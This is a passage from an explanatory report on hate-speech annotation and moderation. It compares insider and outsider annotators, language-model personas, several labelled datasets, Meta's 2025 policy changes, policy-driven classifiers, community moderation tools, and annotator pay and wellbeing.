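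These results support keeping more information about disagreement, but they are weaker evidence for recruiting insiders, because nobody knows which HateXplain annotators were insiders. The annotators also highlighted the words that justified their labels. When one chose "hate speech" and another chose "offensive", they had usually highlighted much the same words, which suggests that they set different thresholds for hate speech. A clearer rule might settle many of these cases, but others might still need an insider, because two people can highlight the same word and understand it differently.

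### Language models with insider personas

Instructing a language model to play an insider requires no labels from insiders. Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, tested three hypotheses about insider and outsider personas. They expected insider personas to identify hate more accurately than outsider personas. They also expected insider personas to raise more false alarms and outsider personas to miss more hate. Their third hypothesis was that detailed personas would do better than simple ones.

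They used 1,200 statements about six groups from ToxiGen, the machine-generated collection that also supplied many of the ModelCitizens posts. A simple persona was one sentence telling the model that it was, for example, a Black data annotator. The table gives the share of hateful statements that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash missed with simple personas and without any persona.

| Target group | Insider persona | Outsider persona | No persona |
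|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 42.2% | 44.4% | 33.3% |
| Mexican people | 69.9% | 72.8% | 62.1% |
| Muslims | 58.6% | 61.3% | 47.8% |
| Jewish people | 60.2% | 60.2% | 49.5% |
| LGBTQ people | 64.9% | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Women | 59.8% | 68.5% | 45.7% |

Insider personas missed less hate than outsider personas for five of the six groups, though some differences were tiny, such as two statements out of 90 for Black people. Insider personas raised more false alarms for only three groups, so the second hypothesis was only partly right.

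The model's overall F1 score was higher with no persona than with an insider or outsider persona for all six groups. Both kinds of persona made it less likely to flag anything. Gajewska and colleagues write that models without personas typically fall between the insider and outsider versions, but their figures for simple personas contradict this.

For the detailed personas, the system looked up related Wikipedia articles and used them to invent a character. With these personas, Gemini's insider version did better than the version without a persona for four groups. Its outsider version did so for three groups, and did better than the insider version on statements about Black and Mexican people. This suggests that the background information may have helped more than the identity, much as notes on vocabulary helped human outsiders. A version with the Wikipedia material but no character would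 have tested this.

The system also gave its invented characters opinions. For a statement about immigration, it created Eleanor Ainsworth, a devout Catholic from a small town who favours stricter border controls. If she fails to recognise hostility towards immigrants, the reason may be the politics the model gave her rather than her being an outsider.

The study doesn't show how well any persona matches real insiders, because Gajewska and colleagues scored the models against labels from Mechanical Turk workers without knowing which groups those workers belonged to. The labels that Suvarna and colleagues collected from insiders for ToxiGen statements would make a better test.

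### Comparing personas with real groups

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) gave 23 open models profiles such as "woman" or "Black" and measured whether each profile brought the model's spread of ratings closer to that of real people in that group. One of the three tasks was to rate the offensiveness of Reddit comments on a five-point scale.

On that task, telling chat-style models to answer as a Black annotator moved their ratings further from those of Black annotators, by the equivalent of one more step on about 30% of the ratings. Black annotators rated the comments about 0.2 points more offensive than average, but the instruction raised the models' ratings by about 0.3. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet telling the models to answer as a woman raised their ratings by about 0.16 points. The models' ratings seem to reflect an assumption that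 women and minorities take more offence.

Models given no profile still match some annotators more closely than others. Occhipinti and colleagues found that they were generally closest to white, college-educated annotators. *The Ghost Annotator*, a study of content moderation data, reports that models profiled on three collections were closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa.

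More detailed profiles have not solved the problem. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) asked five small models to predict toxicity ratings, using every combination of up to eight attributes. Four of the models did best with one to three attributes and the fifth with none. The comparison favours short profiles, because there are 92 combinations of one to three attributes but only one full profile, so the best short profile will look good partly by luck. Still, the full profile did significantly worse than the best one for most of the models.

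The strongest models of late 2026 may play these roles better than the models in these studies. Gajewska and colleagues used two inexpensive commercial models from 2025, and the largest model that Occhipinti and colleagues tested had 70 billion parameters. Giorgi and colleagues used an even smaller, older model to compare personas with real annotators. But larger models in the Occhipinti study gained no more from a profile than smaller ones, even though they matched people's ratings better overall. The profiles in that study described annotators in general, so it did not test how well a model predicts Black people's views of posts about Black people.

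### Applying a policy and reporting a group's view

A model that applies a written policy doesn't need a persona. If the policy bans comparing people to vermin, the correct label is the same whether the prompt describes the model as Jewish, Catholic or nothing in particular. A persona might still help by leading the model to use relevant information. Gajewska and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a prompt that described the model as Black seemed to make it account for reclaimed uses of the n-word. But a developer can put that information in the prompt without any stereotypes that come with a persona. Insiders are more useful for explaining such words and for checking the labels used to test the model.

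Researchers who want to use a model to report what a group thinks have to compare its answers with those of real members. The test should use new posts and people whose labels the model has never seen, because Orlikowski and colleagues showed that a model can predict familiar annotators well and learn almost nothing that applies to others. It should also compare the full spread of answers, because a model can predict the majority label correctly without showing how many members disagree.

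A model that passes this test can still become outdated as slurs and attitudes change, and it may have been tested on posts that nobody found difficult. Fleisig and colleagues therefore recommend using such models' predictions to choose posts on which a community's views would be most useful, and warn that the models are "no substitute for adequate representation" in the data.

For example, a project with 50,000 posts could use a model to predict where insiders will disagree with the majority, then ask five insiders to label each of the 2,000 posts it flags. At the 45 cents per text that Chance and colleagues paid, this would cost $4,500, compared with $112,500 for the whole collection. The insiders should also label a random sample of the other 48,000 posts to check for disagreements the model missed.

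## How annotation projects and platforms choose and instruct annotators

A project can recruit annotators from the group under attack and still ask them to apply the researchers' written definitions, whatever their own opinion of a post. The two approaches can look like alternatives, partly because experiments tend to study one or the other.

### Women applying researchers' definitions

*ALTO* (Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues, 2026) studies technology-facilitated gender-based violence in 3,022 posts in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili. This violence includes online insults, threats and the publication of private details aimed at women or at sexual and gender minorities. The researchers worked with civil society organisations in Jordan, Kenya, Benin and Nigeria, which ran tiplines where people could forward abuse they had seen and drew up the keywords for searching X. Local knowledge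 therefore influenced which posts were collected, before anyone labelled them.

The annotators were all women and native speakers from the regions concerned. They either belonged to the partner organisations or worked for them as consultants. Two annotators labelled each language, and an expert from the research team settled their disagreements. The task was prescriptive, and the researchers supplied definitions and worked examples.

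After each of the first two batches, the researchers and annotators met to discuss the posts they had disagreed about. The original definition of gendered content did not make clear how to label a post that insults a man with a slur for women. The group decided that such a post is gendered but usually isn't gender-based violence, because it doesn't directly target a woman or a gender minority. They made an exception for egregious slurs that would probably distress readers from the targeted group. Annotators then relabelled earlier posts under the revised guidelines.

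The insiders' disagreement was useful because it exposed a gap in the rule. A majority vote would have labeled each post without closing the gap. The exception also asks annotators to judge how the targeted group would react, and being a woman may help with that, even on a prescriptive task.

Agreement was still only moderate. For whether a post was gendered, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.40 in Arabic, 0.55 in Swahili and 0.66 in French. It ranged from 0.47 to 0.54 for the broad type of harm and from 0.45 to 0.63 for the detailed type. These are well below the kappa of 0.78 that Röttger and colleagues obtained with full guidelines, but the posts were probably harder to label, because after the first batch Zhang and colleagues mainly chose posts that a model was uncertain about or that differed from those already labelled. They published no agreement figures from before the revision, so the effect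 of the new guidelines is unknown.

### The same insult under another rulebook

Zhang and colleagues modelled their recruitment on an earlier collection about sexism, *SemEval-2023 Task 10* (Kirk, Yin and colleagues, 2023). For that collection, 19 women labelled 20,000 comments from Reddit and Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Each woman first had to pass a difficult test of 200 comments. The guidelines contained definitions, examples and borderline cases, and the researchers revised them in response to the annotators' feedback. Three women labelled each comment. If they disagreed about whether it was sexist, a team of two researchers and two of the most experienced annotators, all women, decided.

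Unlike ALTO's guidelines, these count the casual use of a slur for women as sexist even if the writer does not mean to attack women. In one of their examples, the writer tells someone to stop being "such a little bitch". This category accounts for 910 of the 4,854 sexist comments, or about 19%.

A man who says this to a male friend has made a sexist comment under the guidelines of Kirk and colleagues, but under ALTO's he has used gendered language and usually hasn't committed gender-based violence. Women applied both sets of guidelines, so the annotators' gender does not explain the different labels. They were looking for sexism in one project and gender-based violence in the other, and sexism is the broader category in this case.

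Insiders with detailed guidelines also made mistakes. The ten best classifiers in a public competition all gave a different label from the gold label on 162 of the 4,000 test comments. Two of the researchers reread 100 of these comments and concluded that the gold label was wrong for 24. The annotators had missed sexism in 17 and wrongly reported it in seven. They often had trouble distinguishing a remark about one woman from a generalisation about women. The researchers considered nine of the 24 possible grey areas.

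An error rate of 24% would be a large overestimate for the whole collection, because these comments were unusually difficult. But the exercise suggests that projects could audit insiders' labels with little effort by rereading the posts on which several classifiers contradict them. This won't catch mistakes that the classifiers have learned to reproduce.

Recruiting women does not provide insiders for every comment about women. The definition of sexism includes abuse that targets, for example, Black women or Muslim women. Of the 12 annotators who answered a survey about their background, most were white, one was Black British and one was of mixed South Asian and white background. When abuse combined sexism and racism, most of them shared the target's gender but not her race.

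### A codebook that annotators could extend

In *TIDEs*, Lameiro, Dunagan and colleagues (2025) gave insiders more influence over the definition. They collected 3,479 posts from YouTube, Reddit, Tumblr and Truth Social. The lead researcher and one of four hired annotators independently labelled each post as transphobic or not. All the annotators were trans or nonbinary, and the team checked in an initial meeting that they were familiar with transphobia online.

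The researchers started with a codebook of common examples, such as misgendering people or calling trans people mentally ill. They told annotators that the list was incomplete and asked them to add to it and use their own judgement. This falls between the prescriptive and descriptive approaches, since annotators used personal judgement but had to agree on a single label for each post.

The two annotators initially disagreed on 543 posts, or 15.6%, and resolved the disagreements in meetings. If each annotator used each label about as often as it appears in the final collection, their kappa was about 0.68, which is high for a task with such open instructions. However, the researchers had deliberately collected posts from communities that were openly hostile to trans people and from others that supported them, which probably made many posts easy to label.

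In one of the disputed comments, the writer expressed surprise that people called someone a girl when "he looks like a guy". One annotator thought the writer was misgendering a trans woman, and the other thought the writer was defending a trans man. Both knew a great deal about transphobia, but they couldn't tell from the text which reading was right. They labelled it transphobic because the writer had inferred someone's gender from their appearance, which was a problem on either reading. That is a decision about what should count as transphobia, and other trans people might have decided differently.

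Discussion can correct misunderstandings, but it can also give one person a lot of influence. The lead researcher helped label every post, and the other person in each meeting was a project employee. For many difficult posts, the team recorded notes and extra categories, such as "anti-queer" or "uninformed", so that people who use the collection can make a different choice. Dorn and colleagues also gave gender-queer annotators a written definition. They point out that nobody has established how many members of a group must find a use of a slur harmful before it counts as harmful.

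### Annotators chosen for language and local knowledge

Tonneau and colleagues audited whether Twitter enforced its own policy, so that policy was the right standard for the labels. They recruited 36 annotators through targeted outreach, three for each of eight languages and three for each of four English-speaking countries. They looked for language skills, local knowledge and annotation experience, but not for membership of a target group. Where a language had several regional varieties, they tried to include people from different places.

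Annotators labelled a tweet hateful if it directly attacked a protected group, or promoted or incited violence against one. They labelled it offensive if it was abusive but did not target such a group. Two people then judged whether each hateful tweet called for violence, and they agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.65.

About 80% of the hateful tweets were still online five months after people posted them. Using Twitter's own definition of hate speech makes this result more persuasive, because the company could not dismiss it as a disagreement over the definition. The labels may still leave out coded insults that only insiders would recognise.

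| Project | Annotators | Instructions | How the project settled disagreements | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Women from the regions concerned | Researchers' definitions, revised after discussion | An expert decided | Through partner organisations |
| Kirk and colleagues | 19 women who passed a test | Detailed guidelines | A team of experts decided | £16 an hour, or £20 for experts |
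| Lameiro and colleagues | Four trans or nonbinary people, with the lead researcher | An open codebook and own judgement | The two annotators discussed the post | $20 an hour |
| Tonneau and colleagues | 36 people with language skills and local knowledge | Twitter's policy | Majority vote, discussion and a researcher's review | $5 to $24 an hour, depending on country and experience |

### When a company changes its policy

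Social media moderators apply their company's policy, so the correct decision about a post can change as soon as the policy does. On 7 January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, rewrote its rules on hate speech. The new rules allow "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation" (Schneider, 2025, *Meta removes many hate speech protections*). Fortune (2025) reported that users could now call gay people mentally ill, while blackface and Holocaust denial remained banned.

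A post that calls trans people mentally ill is transphobic according to the TIDEs codebook but permitted on Facebook. Both labels are correct, because one records whether the post is transphobic and the other whether Facebook allows it. A trans moderator at Facebook who considered the post hateful would have to leave it up, as would a colleague who saw nothing wrong with it.

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes in *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025) how the company's instructions to reviewers changed. Before January 2025, the public rules allowed calls to exclude people by gender only from health and support groups. But unpublished guidance also told reviewers to allow calls for exclusion from sports, and let specialist teams allow calls for exclusion from bathrooms. Since the change, the public rules have allowed both, and ordinary reviewers, not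 just specialists, leave up calls for exclusion from bathrooms.

An outside annotator who carefully followed the old public rules would thus have labelled as violations some posts that Meta had told its reviewers to allow. Lived experience would not have revealed the unpublished exception. The Twitter audit could contain similar errors if Twitter also had unpublished exceptions.

Meta applies its updated rules to everything on its platforms, including old posts. To test compliance with the new policy, anyone who had labelled posts under the earlier one would therefore have to relabel those affected by the change. The original labels would still be useful for studying what Meta used to prohibit.

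Even with the same written policy, Board members disagreed about the two posts they reviewed. One showed a woman confronting a trans woman in a university bathroom, and the other showed a trans girl winning a race. All the members agreed that neither post broke the new hateful conduct rules, but a minority thought that both had broken the old ones, which prohibited calls for exclusion and statements denying that a protected group exists. The majority found no call for exclusion, and Meta argued that misgendering one person did not deny that trans people exist.

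Meta's separate policy on bullying prohibits claims about a private adult's gender identity, but reviewers remove such a post only if the person it targets reports it. Meta says this helps it understand whether the person feels bullied. It told the Board that it would have found the bathroom post in violation if the woman in the video had reported it herself. The outcome can therefore depend on the target's response, regardless of the moderator's own identity. The rule also requires the person under attack to do the reporting, and the Board recommended letting users choose someone to report for them.

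Belonging to the targeted group mattered most when Meta decided what the rules should be. The Board was concerned that Meta had not published any assessment of the changes' effects on human rights. It asked the company to identify and reduce harm to LGBTQIA+ people, and to remove the word "transgenderism" from the policy, saying that rules should use neutral language. Meta's reply, *Gender Identity Debate Videos*, states that the company had assessed the risks beforehand and would study whether it could carry out the recommendations. The Advocate later reported that Meta had still not removed the word, and that the Board's policy recommendations are not binding. Hiring more trans moderators would have changed little of this, because moderators don't write the policy.

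### Models that take a policy as input

When a policy changes, developers of a conventional classifier need new labels to retrain it. Some newer models, such as OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-safeguard, instead take the policy as input along with each post. A developer who wants to allow previously banned content can edit the policy and run the model again.

Zhang and colleagues tested both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard on ALTO. They wrote a policy that defined gender-based violence, listed the permitted labels, explained what to do in ambiguous cases and gave eight worked examples. They also trained a smaller model for each language on the women's labels. The table compares these smaller models with the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard.

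| Language | Abuse missed: gpt-oss-safeguard | Abuse missed: trained on ALTO | Wrongly flagged, as a share of all flags: gpt-oss-safeguard | Wrongly flagged, as a share of all flags: trained on ALTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 38% | 21% | 11% | 16% |
| French | 32% | 21% | 37% | 30% |
| Swahili | 61% | 22% | 24% | 40% |

The model given the policy missed far more abuse, especially in Swahili. It missed about half of the indirect hostility, such as stereotypes and condescending remarks, in Arabic and French, and 62% of it in Swahili. It also missed 56% of the open insults in Swahili.

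The comparison favours the trained models somewhat. The test posts were new to them, but the same women had labelled both the training and test posts, so the models could have learned those women's labelling habits. The tests also left out about 30% of the collection, mostly posts without a settled label, so all the models would probably do worse on the full range of posts.

The written policy may have caused some of the errors. It does not mention slurs for women aimed at men, although the annotators had already settled how to label them. One instruction applies the "gendered" label to all gendered content, while another, read literally, limits it to harmless posts. One of the eight examples, labeled as gendered, is a post that publishes a male politician's phone number because of his views on abductions. An experienced annotator would probably ask about such contradictions, whereas a model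 has to answer without asking.

Insiders can still help write the policy, including the exceptions that outsiders wouldn't think of. They can also supply hard cases, both as examples in the policy and as tests of the model. In African French, for example, "go facile" means an easy girl, but women also use it as a reclaimed term. Models trained on ALTO flagged a post in which the writer said that a man had clearly taken her for one. An insider could add the post to the test set and explain why it is harmless.

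The third job is to audit the model's errors. Reviewers who read only the posts a model flags will never see what it missed, which was most of the abuse in Swahili. Reading random unflagged posts is inefficient because hate speech is rare. If 0.29% of posts are hateful, as on Twitter, and a model catches half of them, 1,000 unflagged posts will contain only one or two that it missed. Insiders can find missed posts faster by starting with those that a classifier scored just below the cut-off. Tonneau and colleagues found that about half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. This approach would still miss many posts that a classifier scores as harmless because it doesn't recognise a phrase. Tiplines like ALTO's can help with these, since people report the abuse they come across.

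Perspective API, which many of the studies above used for comparison, doesn't take policies as input. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close after 31 December 2026, and the company won't help users move to another tool. It accepted requests for new access only until February. Jigsaw attributes the closure partly to lower demand for a separate tool now that AI is more capable. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, treat the closure as a lesson for researchers who rely on such services for measurement. Once Perspective closes, nobody will be able to repeat the comparisons by running new posts through it.

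### Moderation run by the community concerned

Some communities moderate for themselves. Blacksky, founded by the technologist Rudy Fraser, runs feeds and a moderation service for Black users of the social network Bluesky. Bluesky lets independent services label posts and accounts, and users choose which services to follow and whether to hide labelled material or see a warning. Blacksky has labels for anti-Black harassment and misogynoir (hostility towards Black women), among other problems.

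This approach answers the argument from standing better than hiring Black moderators to enforce a company's own rules. People from the community choose what to label, and users who disagree can stop using the service. It doesn't settle disagreements within the community, since Black users can differ over reclaimed slurs, as the annotators did in the study by Chance and colleagues. A label also protects only the service's subscribers, and others on Bluesky may still see the post.

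Trans people have built similar tools. Lameiro and colleagues describe Shinigami Eyes, a browser extension that marks accounts and websites as anti-trans or trans-friendly, partly based on users' reports. Another system, Aegis, lets trans communities on Twitch and Discord report and permanently ban people who harass them. On X, users shared lists of transphobic accounts to block, one with more than 200,000 names. Many of the automated tools for using these lists stopped working when X began charging more for access to its data.

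Community moderation therefore still depends on the platform's cooperation. Lameiro and colleagues trained and released their own model partly so that trans people would not have to rely on a company that might later become hostile to them. They plan to use it in a browser extension that lets people label posts the model missed, which would also help the model keep up with new coded language.

### Distress, pay and privacy

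How much abuse annotators read depends on how a project selects posts, as well as on how many each person reads. In the Twitter audit, each annotator read 45,000 tweets, of which only about 170 on average were hateful. The 19 women in the sexism project each labelled an average of about 3,200 comments, of which about 770 were sexist. The lead researcher on TIDEs read all 1,572 transphobic posts in the collection, and the other annotators read an average of about 390 each. Searching for hate speech saves labour, but annotators then read much more abuse per hour.

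For an insider, much of that abuse is about people like her. All 12 women who answered the survey by Kirk and colleagues had seen others targeted by sexism online, and seven had been targets themselves. That experience helped qualify them for the work, but it may also make the work harder. None of the four projects in the table above compared distress among insiders and outsiders, so they cannot show how much harder the work is for insiders.

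Zhang and colleagues trained all annotators to recognise trauma and limit its effects before they started work. They also reduced the amount of reading by using models to select about 3,000 of the 19,000 collected posts. Lameiro and colleagues encouraged frequent breaks and told annotators that they could stop at any time without penalty. Tonneau and colleagues warned annotators about the content in advance and allowed them to withdraw.

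There is little evidence about how well these measures work. Kirk and colleagues surveyed their annotators at the end of the project and reported that, overall, the annotators had found the mental health support adequate. Some wanted a workshop on the findings to see what their work had achieved. The overall response is encouraging, but people may hesitate to criticise an employer who might hire them again. The survey also can't show whether the work made anyone feel worse, because nobody measured how the annotators felt at the start.

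Annotators' pay varies widely. The Mechanical Turk workers who labelled the Measuring Hate Speech collection received roughly $8.60 an hour. The women who labelled comments for Kirk and colleagues earned £16 an hour, and the annotators on TIDEs earned $20. Tonneau and colleagues adjusted pay to local labour markets, which explains some of the range from $5 to $24. Zhang and colleagues paid partner organisations for the annotation work, which supports groups that already work on the problem, but they give no hourly rate, so readers can't tell what the annotators received.

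Publishing annotators' backgrounds helps other researchers judge whether they were insiders, but it can also make them identifiable. Lameiro and colleagues disclosed that their annotators were trans or nonbinary and how much they were paid, because they considered both facts relevant to the quality of the data and the workers' wellbeing. They hired only four annotators, so acquaintances might easily work out who the four were. Acquaintances might also recognise ALTO's annotators, because it names its partner organisations and gives details such as country, age range or education for teams of two to four women.

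Kirk and colleagues made their survey optional and reported the answers as totals for the group. They also attached an anonymous identification number to each annotator's labels, so that researchers can study differences between individuals without knowing who they are. Because the survey answers were reported as totals, nobody can check whether the Black annotator, for example, labelled comments about Black women differently. A project could ask annotators before they start which details it may publish, and share the more sensitive ones only with researchers who agree to keep them private.
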